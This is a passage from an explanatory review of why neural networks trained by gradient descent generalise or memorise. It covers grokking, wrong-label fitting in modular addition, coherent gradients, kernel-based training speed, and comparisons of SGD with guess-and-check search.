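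Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential function inside the softmax with one that grows much more slowly. The network then grokked without regularisation even though its weights grew, so grokking does not require shrinking weights. The new function also changes the shape of the loss, so preventing rounding errors may not be the only reason it worked. Higher-precision arithmetic alone let networks progress further on larger training sets, but not on the one used here.

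They also changed the optimiser to remove the part of each gradient that only scales up the scores. Networks trained this way generalised quickly, without the long memorising phase. This is direct evidence that the optimiser matters, but not that ordinary gradient descent favours generalising. In this task, much of the ordinary gradient just makes the network more confident in memorised answers.

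A toy model shows more precisely what can move a network off a memorised fit when there is no penalty on its weights. In the model of Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, each example has a weak core feature that always reveals the label and many noise features that reveal nothing. The output is

u × v × (core feature) + w · (noise features)

where u, v and the list w are adjustable. The core feature is small, so u and v change slowly, whereas w quickly adapts to accidental links between noise and labels. With 400 examples and 360 noise features, this early fit gives high training accuracy but cannot bring the squared error to zero. The remaining error gradually pushes up u × v, and test accuracy rises late, without weight decay. If there are more noise features than examples, memorising can remove the error completely. Nothing then drives the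 model to learn the core feature, and test accuracy ends at about chance. In one experiment with a very weak core feature, strong weight decay also prevented the model from reaching 95% test accuracy, because the penalty outweighed the benefit of learning the feature.

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, give a related account for neural networks. A network first fits the data using the features that its random initial weights provide, and only later changes those features. In this account too, grokking depends on a slow process that continues after the training loss is low.

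The noise in small batches may also help. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) replaced 35% of the training answers in addition modulo 97 with random ones. Without regularisation, networks fitted nearly all the wrong answers and still got nearly all the test pairs right. With strong weight decay, they gave the correct answers even where the training answers were wrong. Smaller batches had a similar effect without explicit regularisation. But these runs had the same number of epochs and therefore more updates, which the lower learning rate only partly offset, so some of the benefit may have come from more training.

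### Pope's hypothesis and Shah's rival reading

In *Hypothesis*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Pope (2022) proposes an explanation that does not depend on weight decay, which is that SGD favours general circuits because they receive more reinforcement. A circuit that gives correct answers for many examples gains strength from each of them, whereas one that stores a single answer gains strength only from its own example, and updates for all the others tend to erode it. Pope expects small circuits to merge step by step into larger ones until a single circuit computes the rule. Weight decay and noise would speed this up by eroding the small circuits faster.

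Pope defines how general a circuit is by the number of training examples it gets right. A circuit that stores two answers is therefore more general than a circuit that stores one, although neither helps with new examples. A preference for general circuits in this sense would lead to generalisation only if covering more training examples eventually requires the real rule.

Rohin Shah, later an author of the efficiency account, had proposed a different explanation. He suggested that gradient descent quickly finds a function that memorises, then moves more or less at random until it finds the rule, where it stays because the loss is lower. The memorising function is complicated, and training can make it only moderately confident, with a probability of perhaps 0.95 for each correct answer. The rule is simpler and can easily reach 0.99. In the comments on Pope's post, Shah accepted that most networks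 probably learn by merging small circuits. He thought grokking was an exception that occurs when a task has only two solutions, with no useful steps between them.

Shah suggested that progress after the start of grokking is slow only because the gradients are tiny by then, so a much higher learning rate should speed it up. Tom Lieberum tested this informally on modular addition. Raising the rate 5 or 10 times sped up learning, but raising it 100 times ruined accuracy. In Pope's own runs, the network generalised sooner with a rate 50 times higher but never fully generalised with one 10 times higher, and training accuracy collapsed at first in both. On permutations, Lieberum found that a higher rate never helped. Shah conceded that one cannot simply raise the rate once grokking starts. These results count against Shah's prediction, but they are not evidence for Pope's explanation, because Pope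 had argued that faster learning would not have favoured either one.

Pope's argument relies partly on the circuit for a memorised example decaying during updates that leave that example out. Varma and colleagues observed grokking in full-batch training, where every update uses the whole training set, so grokking does not require this kind of forgetting. This leaves Pope's idea that examples with a shared pattern push the weights in the same direction. Ungrokking also limits the hypothesis, because stored answers replace the rule even though the rule covers every remaining training example and each stored answer covers only one. If SGD is biased towards general circuits, weight decay can override that bias.

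### Wrong labels before correct ones

In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) found that networks fitted wrong labels before correct ones early in training. This suggests that shared patterns do not always receive the strongest push. If they did, networks should fit the correct labels first. Liu and Lu used addition modulo 113, with half of all pairs for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing, and gave a chosen share of the training pairs a random wrong answer. Their two-layer networks had between 17 and 4,097 hidden units, and most runs used AdamW, a form of Adam with weight decay, for 200,000 full-batch epochs.

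In the first few hundred epochs, accuracy on the wrong labels rose slightly earlier than accuracy on the correct ones. This happened in large networks that could fit all the training data and in more strongly regularised ones that could not, and with every optimiser tested, including SGD. The gap was larger when fewer labels were wrong.

Liu and Lu explain this with the gradient. Let g_c be the sum of the gradients for the n_c correctly labelled examples, and g_w the sum for the n_w wrongly labelled ones. A full-batch step follows the total, g_c + g_w. For a small step, the reduction in loss per example is proportional to

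correct labels: g_c · (g_c + g_w) / n_c

wrong labels: g_w · (g_c + g_w) / n_w

The dot product of two directions in weight space is positive when they broadly agree. Liu and Lu found that g_c · g_w was negative at the start of training, so progress on each group partly hindered progress on the other, but both still improved. In an invented example with 900 correct labels and 100 wrong ones, let g_c · g_c be 10, g_w · g_w be 5 and g_c · g_w be −1. Progress is then (10 − 1)/900 = 0.01 per correct label and (5 − 1)/100 = 0.04 per wrong one.

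Liu and Lu attribute the difference to the small size of the wrongly labelled group. Size alone cannot explain it, because a smaller group usually has a smaller total gradient as well. The structure of the addition table may explain the rest, though this is untested. Each number appears with each answer exactly once in the full table, so a shortcut such as "70 usually goes with 17" never works for correct labels. Random wrong labels sometimes pair the same number and answer more than once by chance, which gives the network a few such shortcuts to use early in training.

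The result may depend on full-batch training. When every update uses the whole training set, each wrong label contributes to every step. With small batches, a step that helps to fit the wrong labels in one batch generally doesn't help to fit those in the next. Liu and Lu argue that small batches should shrink or eliminate memorisation's lead, but they did not measure this. Most experiments in which networks learned patterns before memorising used small batches.

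Liu and Lu also report the effect on MNIST's handwritten digits, but their figures there do not show memorisation.

| Share of wrong labels | Full-batch epoch | Accuracy on wrong labels | Accuracy on correct labels | Expected on wrong labels without memorising |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 1 | 10.87% | 2.86% | 10.8% |
| 5% | 2 | 6.47% | 46.29% | 6.0% |
| 20% | 1 | 10.75% | 2.89% | 10.8% |
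| 20% | 2 | 5.71% | 48.09% | 5.8% |

The last column is calculated rather than measured. If a network has learned nothing about the wrong labels and identifies the true digit 2.86% of the time, it gives one of the nine other digits the other 97.14% of the time. A wrong label drawn evenly from those nine will then match its answer about 10.8% of the time by luck. The reported figures are close to the calculated ones in all four rows. Memorisation's apparent lead on MNIST therefore comes from a network that was still worse than chance at recognising digits after one update. In modular addition, luck would match less than 1% of the wrong labels, so it cannot explain networks that go on to fit them completely.

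### A rule hidden behind wrong answers

Liu and Lu's other main result is that a network can learn the rule while also fitting wrong labels. When 80% of the training answers were wrong, their networks did poorly on new pairs. Each hidden unit in these networks has three lists of 113 weights, one for each input number and one for the answer, and each list can be written as a sum of waves of different frequencies. For each unit, Liu and Lu found the strongest frequency in the answer weights and kept only that frequency in all three lists. The filtered network had near-perfect test accuracy. A network made from the removed frequencies still fitted many of the wrong labels but did poorly on new pairs.

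About 1,300 training pairs still had correct answers. The wrong answers were spread over 112 possibilities, so they largely cancelled out, as the wrong labels probably did in Ketha and Ramaswamy's probes of image networks. Using the filter requires knowing in advance that the rule consists of waves, but the filter does not supply the rule. For addition, the positions of the two input waves must add up to the position of the answer wave. The filter does not change the positions learned in training, and in the trained networks they roughly met this condition.

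The separation was less clean in a transformer, where a similar filter raised test accuracy from 76.8% to 87.8% and reduced accuracy on the wrong labels from 100% to 36.8%. Removing whole units, without using the wave structure, helped much less than filtering, so the rule and the stored answers evidently share many units.

These results do not isolate gradient descent as the cause. Weight decay was on by default. When Liu and Lu used SGD, only one of the combinations of learning rate and weight decay they tried led to noticeable generalisation, and test accuracy was still low, though rising, after 200,000 epochs.

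### What decides the order

Networks trained on arithmetic do not always memorise first. Prieto and colleagues gave each number a random code of 14 binary digits instead of a list of 113 entries with a single 1. The shorter inputs were harder to memorise, and training and test accuracy then rose together without regularisation. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) removed grokking from arithmetic tasks and produced it on images and language. Varma and colleagues attribute the grokking on non-arithmetic tasks to very large initial weights.

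A simple explanation for these reversals is that training makes whichever reduction in loss is easiest. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, a forum post from a 2023 research programme, tested this idea on images that combined a handwritten digit with a pattern. Either was enough to identify the label, but the digits had shapes in common, while the network had to memorise the patterns. When the two tasks were set to similar difficulty, the network learned both at similar rates.

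Gradient descent can therefore memorise even when a generalising solution exists. On arithmetic tasks, it can reach a memorising solution first, stay at or near it for about 100,000 updates, and, with weight decay and too little data, return to memorising after learning the rule. It may still be biased towards generalising on photographs, where broad patterns can reduce the loss before the network has memorised anything. An addition table has few such partial patterns, and the full rule may take far longer to learn than the individual answers.

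## Why gradient descent fits shared patterns faster

How quickly gradient descent fits a pattern depends largely on how many training examples share it. Each step combines the changes that would reduce the loss on individual examples. A change that helps many examples is larger than one that helps a single example, because each example it helps contributes to it. Researchers have worked this out exactly for linear models and extremely wide networks, and have tested the idea in ordinary networks.

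### The solution nearest the starting point

The earlier two-weight model has output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, which can be written as w·x. If we train it on a single example with input x = (1, 2) and correct output 5, using the loss ½(w·x − 5)², the gradient is (w·x − 5)x. Every step therefore moves the weights parallel to (1, 2), and the error affects only the step's size and sign.

Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and the weights start at (0, 0). The output is 0, which is 5 too low, so the first step adds 0.1 × 5 × (1, 2) = (0.5, 1). The output is now 2.5, and the error has halved. Each later step halves it again, and the weights approach (1, 2). If the weights start at (4, −2) instead, the output is also 0 and the steps are the same, but the weights approach (5, 0), which fits equally well.

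The input (2, −1) is perpendicular to the training input, so training never changes the model's answer to it, which stays at 0 in the run from (0, 0) and at 10 in the run from (4, −2). With more examples, each step is a sum of multiples of the training inputs, so the part of the starting weights perpendicular to all of them doesn't change. A linear model trained by SGD therefore ends at the solution nearest its starting point, as Montanari and Urbani (2025) note in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*. If it starts at zero, this is the solution with the smallest norm (the overall size of the weights). Here (1, 2) has a norm of about 2.24 and (5, 0) has a norm of 5.

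The solution depends on the algorithm as well as the starting point. A method that used only the sign of each part of the gradient would change both weights by the same amount. From (0, 0), it would end at about (1.67, 1.67), which also fits. The preference for small norms therefore comes from combining gradient descent with a start at zero. A standard matrix formula also gives gradient descent's solution, without any training.

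A small norm can favour generalisation because one weight on a shared feature can replace many separate ones. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022) illustrates this with a linear model that has six weights and four training examples, each labelled +1 or −1. Each example has a shared feature and a private one, as in Nakkiran and colleagues' model, but here both features always equal the label.

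A memorising solution has a weight of 1 on each of the four private features and 0 on the shared one. Its squared norm is 4, and its output for a new example is 0. The solution with the smallest norm has a weight of 0.8 on the shared feature and 0.2 on each private one. Its squared norm is 0.8, and its output for a new example has the correct sign and a magnitude of 0.8.

The solution with the smallest norm does not always predict best, even in this example. Putting a weight of 1 on the shared feature and 0 on the others gives a slightly larger squared norm, 1, but predicts new examples exactly. In a multi-layer network, gradient descent does not always find the solution with the smallest norm, and rescaling the layers can change the norm without changing any prediction. Chatterjee and Zielinski therefore look for an explanation in the gradients of individual examples.

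### When gradients add up

*Coherent Gradients* (Chatterjee, 2020) proposed that similar examples have similar gradients, which reinforce each other when gradient descent averages them. For a small step, the average loss falls by roughly the learning rate times the squared length of the average gradient. Suppose there are 100 examples, each with a gradient of length 1. If all the gradients are identical, their average also has length 1. If they are all perpendicular to each other, each one contributes 0.01 in its own direction, and the average has length √(100 × 0.01²) = 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.01, one step therefore lowers the average loss by about 0.01 when the gradients are identical and 0.0001 when they are perpendicular.

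The six-weight model lies between these extremes. All four examples contribute to the gradient for the shared weight, but only one contributes to the gradient for each private weight. The shared weight therefore moves four times as fast and ends four times as large.

Chatterjee connects this to generalisation by asking what would happen if one example were missing. The shared weight would still receive a push from the other three, whereas the private weight for that example would not move at all. Learning theory has established that a method generalises well if its results depend little on any single example. (Badger's argument about stability concerned small changes to the weights instead.)

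Extra layers can strengthen the preference for shared features. Chatterjee and Zielinski replaced each weight in the model with a product of two weights, as in a simple two-layer network. The gradient for each weight in a pair is then proportional to the other weight, so pairs that have already grown grow faster. If all the weights start at 0.01, each weight in the shared pair has to grow about 100-fold to fit the data. With small steps, the weights in the private pairs grow only by the fourth root of that factor, about 3.2-fold, because the gradient with respect to each private pair's product is a quarter as large. Each private feature ends up contributing about 0.001 to the output, compared with 0.2 in the one-layer model.

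The same arithmetic shows how a bad start can reverse the outcome. If the private weights start at 0.5 and the shared ones at 0.01, the private pairs need only double to fit the data. The shared pair grows about 15-fold in that time but is still so small that the output for a new example is about 0.02 instead of 1. In simulations of a similar model, Chatterjee and Zielinski found that training overcame a moderate disadvantage of this kind but not an extreme one. This agrees with the results of Liu and colleagues, who obtained poor solutions by starting from weights fitted to random labels.

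### Measuring coherence

To test the idea in real networks, Chatterjee and Zielinski defined coherence as

α = (squared length of the average gradient) ÷ (average squared length of the gradients)

For m examples, α is 1 if the gradients are identical and 1/m if they are perpendicular. They report m × α and interpret it as the number of examples that each example helps at a given step, including itself. In the six-weight model, m × α is 2.5, because each example helps itself fully and each of the three others half as much.

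Researchers trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on ImageNet and on a version with Gaussian noise in place of the photographs. They used plain SGD without explicit regularisation and measured coherence, the number of examples helped by a training step on one example, in samples of 50,000. With photographs, each example helped about 40 examples at the peak and about 20 while most of the learning took place. With noise, the number usually stayed below 5, and a typical example helped only one or two.

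AlexNet did not fit this pattern as well. On noise, its coherence also reached about 40, although the peak came later in training and was less than half the peak for photographs. Chatterjee and Zielinski examined each layer separately and found that gradients in the first layer were almost perpendicular to one another on noise but not on photographs. They suggest that the first layer memorised the examples and that later layers could treat them all alike. This is plausible, but it means that a whole network's coherence can be high even while the network memorises.

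Chatterjee and Zielinski also proved a bound on the gap between training and test loss. The bound depends on coherence, α, through the factor √(2(1 − α)), which shrinks as coherence rises. If each of 50,000 examples helps 20 of them, α is only 0.0004, and the factor is about 0.02% smaller than it would be for perpendicular gradients. The bound therefore cannot explain the difference between photographs and noise, and Chatterjee and Zielinski call it extremely loose.

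Arpit and colleagues had observed that networks reliably learn some examples early. To investigate why, Chatterjee and Zielinski trained ResNet-50 on 500,000 ImageNet photographs that it normally learns early, and separately on 500,000 that it normally learns late. The early group had more coherent gradients and a smaller gap between training and test performance. When the network trained on just one photograph at a time, however, the two kinds did not differ significantly in how many steps they took to learn. An example therefore seems easy because of what it has in common with other examples, not because of anything in the picture alone.

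Coherence also predicts that correct labels should be easier to fit than wrong ones in the same training set. Chatterjee tested this on MNIST by shuffling between 25% and 100% of the labels, and a fully connected network learned the correct labels faster. Chatterjee also estimated how much each group contributed to the fall in loss, using a sample of 400 examples and 600 weights. With 25% or 50% of the labels shuffled, the correct labels contributed more at first and less later. This crossover disappeared when Chatterjee assigned the examples to the two groups at random. Chatterjee also compared the average contribution per example during the first ten steps and called the result "somewhat significant but not overwhelmingly so".

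The mechanism is consistent with Liu and Lu's finding that networks learning modular addition fit wrong labels before correct ones, because which examples have similar gradients depends on the network's current weights. Chatterjee points out that a fully connected network with random starting weights treats two images that differ slightly in brightness similarly, but may not do the same for an image and a shifted copy of it. When a network receives numbers as arbitrary symbols, two addition problems with the same answer have nothing obvious in common. Gradient descent therefore favours patterns that the network already treats as shared, and these may not be the ones that generalise.

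### Suppressing changes that help few examples

If memorising depends on changes that help only a few examples, removing those changes should prevent it. Chatterjee tested this by altering SGD. For each weight, the altered version clipped the highest and lowest of the gradients from the 100 examples in a batch before combining them. A weight could then move far only if many examples pushed it in the same direction.

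On MNIST with shuffled labels, clipping two or more values at each end kept training accuracy from rising above the share of correct labels. For example, with 25% of the labels shuffled, about 77.5% are still correct because some shuffled labels match the original by chance. Stronger clipping reduced overfitting further but also made the correct labels harder to fit, and accuracy could fall again late in training.

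Clipping requires a separate gradient for every example, which takes a lot of computation for large networks. For ImageNet, Chatterjee and Zielinski instead computed the gradients of three groups of 256 examples and took the median of the three values for each weight. For comparison, they also took the average of the three values, which amounts to ordinary SGD. The gap in the table is training accuracy minus test accuracy, in percentage points.

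| Share of training images replaced by noise | Training accuracy, average | Training accuracy, median | Gap, average | Gap, median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | About 100% | Almost 100% | 47.15 | 43.34 |
| Half | About 100% | Just under 50% | 77.13 | 25.90 |
| All | Near 100% | Almost none learned | Not given | Not given |

When half the images were noise, the network that used the median learned the photographs but not the noise. This is good evidence that the network that didn't use the median memorised noise through changes that few examples shared.

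This result is weaker evidence that memorising the noise did much harm. Test accuracy, calculated by subtracting the gap from training accuracy, was about 23% with the average and at most about 24% with the median, so nearly all of the reduction in the gap came from lower training accuracy. The gap on clean photographs also remained large with the median, so suppressing these changes removed only a small part of ordinary overfitting.

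The experiment varied only the method of combining gradients, so it shows that the optimiser can determine whether a network memorises. But ordinary SGD was the method that memorised. It fits shared patterns faster than private ones but, given time, fits both. Batch noise does not seem essential to the bias towards shared patterns, since Chatterjee reports similar generalisation on MNIST when every step used the full training set.

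### Fast and slow patterns of labels

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) turned the same idea into a precise prediction about training speed in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*. They analysed very wide networks with one hidden layer, trained on a squared-error loss. Gradient descent updated only the first layer's weights, using the whole training set at every step.

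The analysis depends on a table of numbers, H, with one row and one column for each training example. The entry for examples i and j measures how much a step that corrects one also changes the output for the other. A function that compares two inputs in this way is a kernel. For this kind of network, with all inputs scaled to length 1,

H for two examples = cos θ × (180° − θ) ÷ 360°

where θ is the angle between their inputs. The entry is 0.5 for identical inputs, about 0.4 at 23 degrees, 0.17 at 60 degrees and 0 for perpendicular inputs.

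Suppose two photographs are 23 degrees apart, so that H has 0.5 on its diagonal and 0.4 elsewhere. If both are labelled +1, correcting one also corrects most of the other, and the error shrinks at a rate of 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. If one is labelled +1 and the other −1, each correction undoes most of the other, and the rate is only 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.1, reducing the error to 1% of its initial value takes 49 steps when the labels match and 459 when they differ.

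Equal errors and opposite errors are the two eigenvectors of this table. An eigenvector is a pattern of errors over the training examples that keeps its shape as it shrinks, and its eigenvalue λ sets the speed. Starting from outputs near zero, the remaining error along an eigenvector after t steps is

remaining error = initial error × (1 − ηλ)ᵗ

where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1, an eigenvector with λ = 1 needs about 44 steps to reach 1% of its initial error, and one with λ = 0.01 needs about 4,603.

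True labels mostly follow fast eigenvectors because similar inputs tend to have the same label. For example, if a dataset has 50 pictures of frogs and 50 of ships, with an angle of 23 degrees between any two pictures of the same class and 90 degrees between pictures of different classes, H has two eigenvalues equal to 0.5 + 49 × 0.4 = 20.1 and 98 equal to 0.1. In the eigenvectors for the two large eigenvalues, all the frogs have one value and all the ships have one value. The true labels lie entirely along these two fast eigenvectors, whereas random labels have on average 98% of their squared length along the slow ones.

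The example can also include noise images. In thousands of dimensions, noise images with mean zero are almost perpendicular to each other, so all 100 eigenvalues are close to 0.5. At a learning rate of 0.04, the formula gives these times:

| Training set | Steps to 1% of the initial error |
| --- | --- |
| Frogs and ships, true labels | 3 |
| Noise images, any labels | 228 |
| Frogs and ships, random labels | About 1,150 |

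Zhang and colleagues saw the same order. They suggested that similar photographs with different labels are hard to separate, and the kernel gives a mechanism for this. The calculated ratios are much larger than the measured ones, partly because real photographs of one class are far less alike, and partly because a network reaches 100% accuracy well before its error is near zero.

Arora and colleagues tested the prediction on two classes of MNIST and two of CIFAR. They calculated H from the images and measured how much of the labels lay along each eigenvector. The true labels lay mostly along the fast eigenvectors, while random labels were spread almost evenly over all the eigenvectors. Gradient descent took longer to fit the random labels, as predicted. They also constructed labels that lay entirely along the slowest eigenvector, and these were extremely slow to fit. This is a stronger test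 than comparing true and random labels, because the researchers had to use the theory to identify the hardest labels in advance.

The same table gives a bound on test loss. If y is the list of n training labels, the main term of the bound is

√(2 yᵀH⁻¹y ÷ n)

yᵀH⁻¹y is small when the labels follow fast eigenvectors, and its square root limits how far the weights have to move. For the frogs and ships, the main term in the theorem's bound is about 0.3 with true labels and 4.4 with random ones. The loss in the theorem cannot exceed 1, so a value of 4.4 gives no guarantee. When Arora and colleagues replaced a growing share of the MNIST and CIFAR labels with random ones, the main term rose in nearly the same way as the test error.

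### What fitting speed does not determine

The kernel H, which explains why random labels take longer to fit, depends on the training inputs, the architecture and the distribution of the initial weights, not on the optimiser. Gradient descent turns differences between H's eigenvalues into differences in fitting speed. A method that divided its step along each eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue λ would fit true and random labels equally fast. It would still reach the same solution as gradient descent, the one nearest the shared starting weights, because in this theory the network behaves like a linear model.

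A variation on the frogs and ships example distinguishes how fast the network learns from how good its final solution is. Five of the 50 frogs are labelled as ships. After three steps, the network's output for a new frog is about 0.79, where +1 means frog and −1 means ship. It still classifies the five mislabelled frogs as frogs, so it has learned the class without fitting the exceptions. After more than a thousand steps, it has fitted the wrong labels too, but its output for a new frog has barely changed, at 0.80. The final solution is good because of how the kernel relates the new frog to the old ones. With a kernel that related pictures in less useful ways, the same optimiser could reach a poor solution.

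The theorem also requires enormous networks, whose width must grow at least with the seventh power of the number of examples. For 1,000 examples, this means around 10²¹ hidden units, ignoring other factors. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the prediction may hold in much narrower networks. In the theory, however, each hidden unit's weights barely move, so H stays almost constant. The weights moved much further in the ordinary networks that Liu and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, and such movement can change which examples a network treats as similar.

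Chatterjee and Zielinski raise this objection too, and add that convolutional networks with a constant kernel perform noticeably worse than ordinary trained ones. They also argue that the kernel account still leaves unexplained why the resulting linear model generalises on real data. The bound of Arora and colleagues partly explains this, but only when the kernel suits the labels.

### Learning first and overfitting later

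Montanari and Urbani analysed two-layer networks that can change their features during training. The inputs are random, and each label depends on a single hidden direction in the input, plus noise. The network has to find that direction to do well on new examples, and it also has to memorise the noise to fit the training set completely. They use gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and measure time as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

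If the output weights start small, the network first finds the hidden direction, and training and test error fall together. The time this takes does not depend on the number of hidden units, m. Test error then stays roughly constant until the training time is comparable to m. After that, training error falls to zero while test error rises, and the network gradually loses the hidden direction, an effect Montanari and Urbani call "feature unlearning".

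The delay arises because memorising noise requires large output weights. A network of this form with m hidden units can fit pure noise only if its output weights reach an average size of about √m, and for most of a run on pure noise they grow roughly like t/√m, where t is training time. Ignoring constant factors, the weights in a network with 100 hidden units have to grow to 10 at a rate of 0.1, which takes a time of 100. With 10,000 hidden units, they have to grow to 100 at a rate of 0.01, which takes a time of 10,000.

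Wider networks thus start to overfit later, but Montanari and Urbani keep the ratio of training examples to weights fixed. For inputs of a given dimension, a network 100 times as wide is trained on 100 times as many examples, so the delay cannot be attributed to width alone.

If the output weights start at a size of about √m, the network skips some or all of the phase in which it finds the hidden direction. It may then do little better on new examples than a linear model, and if the starting weights are large enough, it also fits the noise much sooner.

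Most of these results rely on an approximation from statistical physics, not a complete proof. Simulations of SGD on real two-layer networks agreed well with the approximation. Montanari and Urbani proved that the gap between training and test error stays small until at least a time of about m^(1/4), again ignoring constants. For 10,000 hidden units, that is a time of 10, while the approximation gives 10,000.

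In this model, gradient descent reaches a good solution early and then leaves it for a worse one. Its bias towards shared patterns affects which solutions it passes through, and stopping early preserves the benefit. Because the labels contain noise, every perfect fit has to memorise that noise, so the model does not show that training on clean labels would also end at a worse solution.

Similar delays appear in the theory of diffusion models, image generators that learn to remove noise from pictures. *First Learn, Then Memorize* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of networks whose first layer stays random. As in the kernel account, the network takes a time of about 1/λ to learn a direction in which the loss has curvature λ. The directions fall into a fast group and a slow one, so the model generalises for a long period before it memorises.

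A network can also fit its training data long before memorising it. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) analyses wide networks whose test error is lowest at a training time roughly equal to the input dimension. Their training loss nearly vanishes much later, but they would have to train for vastly longer still before they reproduced their training examples. In between, they generate neither good new samples nor copies of old ones.

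These theories mostly use gradient flow, which has no batches. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) reports experiments that varied the batch size in a network with one hidden layer. The network began to memorise at the same time with batches of eight examples as with the full training set, both when its features stayed nearly fixed and when they changed. The randomness of small batches therefore does not seem to cause the delay, at least in networks this simple.

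## Finding solutions without gradients

Gradient descent fits patterns shared across examples faster than those specific to single examples, but other methods might too. Researchers can test this directly by keeping the network and training data the same, replacing gradient descent with another method, and comparing the test accuracy of the solutions that fit the training data.

In an early test of this kind in 2019, Huang and colleagues trained VGG13, an image network, with 11 gradient methods and two others, one of which chose its steps by solving least-squares problems. Accuracy differed between methods, but all generalised far better than a linear model. They concluded that the shape of the loss surface matters more than the choice of optimiser. However, these methods still reduce the loss step by step, so the experiment cannot show whether good solutions are common or whether moving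 downhill tends to lead to them.

### The volume hypothesis and guess and check

Chiang and colleagues removed the downhill search as well. They were testing their volume hypothesis, the idea that generalising solutions fill far more of weight space than other solutions that fit the same training data.

For example, a classifier with two weights answers "yes" when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive, and its training inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are both labelled "yes". It fits these inputs only if both weights are positive. If we draw each weight uniformly at random between −1 and 1, without using an optimiser, a quarter of the draws fit. Three quarters of those also answer "yes" to the new input (2, −1), because their w₂ is less than 2w₁. If "yes" is the correct answer, generalising solutions fill three times as much space as the other solutions that fit.

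Guess and check applies the same procedure to a real network. The experimenter redraws all the weights after every failed try, so the relative chance of finding each solution depends only on how much of weight space it fills. How much it fills depends on the distribution the weights are drawn from, since weight space has no natural boundary.

If a share p of the draws fits, finding one takes 1/p tries on average. A function that guesses between two classes at random fits n images with probability 1/2ⁿ, which is 1 in 65,536 for 16 images and 1 in 4.3 billion for 32. With ten classes, the probability is 1 in 10¹⁶ for 16 images. Random networks often have a higher chance of fitting than this because they tend to give similar images the same answer. However, Peleg and Hein note that the chance can be lower on very small sets, because many random networks give every image the same answer.

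The number of tries that guess and check needs is closely linked to how well its solutions generalise. Among the draws that fit n images, the share that also get one more image right, averaged over possible images, equals their test accuracy. If that accuracy is 80%, adding an image raises the number of tries by about a quarter, and if it is 50%, the number doubles.

### Equal accuracy at equal loss

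Chiang and colleagues trained LeNet, a small convolutional network with over 10,000 weights, on between 2 and 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. For guess and check, they drew each weight uniformly from the range −1 to 1. A LeNet of this size can fit the training images and still get 10,000 test images wrong, but the solutions found by guess and check did much better than linear models and, by the researchers' measure, about as well as SGD.

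That measure compares networks with similar training losses. Once a LeNet fits the data, scaling up its weights can make the loss arbitrarily small without changing any of its predicted labels. Chiang and colleagues therefore rescaled every layer to a standard size before computing the loss, sorted the networks into bins by this normalised loss, and compared SGD with guess and check within each bin. In *Loss landscape is all you need*, a talk on the work, Chiang acknowledges that SGD would do "much much better" without the bins, because most random solutions have higher losses.

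Guess and check was too slow for larger training sets, so Chiang and colleagues used two other gradient-free methods. Pattern search changes one weight at a time, and random greedy search tries random points near the best weights found so far. With 100 to 1,000 training images from ten classes, these methods generalised about as well as SGD. As the talk points out, this result does not directly support the volume hypothesis. Both methods improve on a starting point in small steps, so their endpoint depends on the starting point and path as well as on volume.

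### A better start for SGD

Peleg and Hein repeated the small-scale comparison in 2024 with 2,000 LeNets from each method, all of which fitted the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When SGD's initial weights also came from the range −1 to 1, as in the earlier experiment, its average test accuracy was 83.6%, compared with 82.8% for guess and check. When SGD started from Kaiming initialisation, a standard method that scales each layer's weights according to the layer's size, its test accuracy was 96.3%.

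Peleg and Hein attribute the difference to the size of the scores. Weights drawn from −1 to 1 are large for this network and produce large scores. As soon as the network classifies every training image correctly, the loss is close to zero, the gradient is tiny, and SGD nearly stops, often with the boundary between the classes still close to some of those images. When SGD starts from smaller weights, it keeps moving after it has fitted every image and pushes the boundary further away. The range of the weights doesn't affect guess and check, because rescaling a layer doesn't change the network's answers.

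In another experiment, they started SGD from weights that guess and check had found, which already fitted the training images. SGD improved test accuracy in almost every case, and its final solutions were about as good as those it reached from ordinary random weights. So at least some of SGD's advantage comes from what it does after training accuracy reaches 100%.

The disagreement is partly about what a fair comparison should hold constant. Chiang and colleagues asked whether SGD beats random solutions with the same normalised loss, while Peleg and Hein asked whether it beats typical random solutions. If SGD helps mainly by reaching solutions with a low normalised loss, comparing networks within bins of normalised loss removes that benefit. Equal test accuracy within bins would still show that SGD contributes nothing else. But Peleg and Hein found that SGD had higher test accuracy within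 bins when it started from good initial weights. This was true even after a single epoch, when its normalised losses were similar to those of guess and check. Chiang and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

Even so, the random solutions were right 82.8% of the time on a task where guessing scores about 50%. The architecture and 16 labelled images were enough to close most of the gap between chance and 96.3%. Few of these networks can have only memorised the training images, because if many had scored at chance, the average would have been well below 82.8%. Peleg and Hein's result counts against the claim that SGD's bias is secondary, but it is consistent with a weaker version of the volume hypothesis, in which most weights that fit natural data generalise to some extent.

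### Separating width from depth

Larger networks often generalise better, and Peleg and Hein used guess and check to test whether the optimiser is responsible. They enlarged a network and compared how test accuracy changed under SGD and under guess and check. They attributed the change to the architecture if it was the same under both methods, and to SGD if it occurred only under SGD.

They applied this test to a small ResNet, a fully connected network and LeNet, using pairs of classes such as the digits 0 and 7, or birds and ships from CIFAR-10. The training sets had at most 32 images. For each training set size, each method had to produce 100 networks that fitted the images, and the researchers repeated this with four different selections of images.

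Widening the network improved SGD's test accuracy but hardly affected guess and check's. The share of random draws that fitted the training images also stayed the same, but this adds little independent evidence because that share is closely linked to the test accuracy of the draws that fit. Peleg and Hein conclude that the benefit of width comes from SGD, which finds boundaries further from the images in wider networks.

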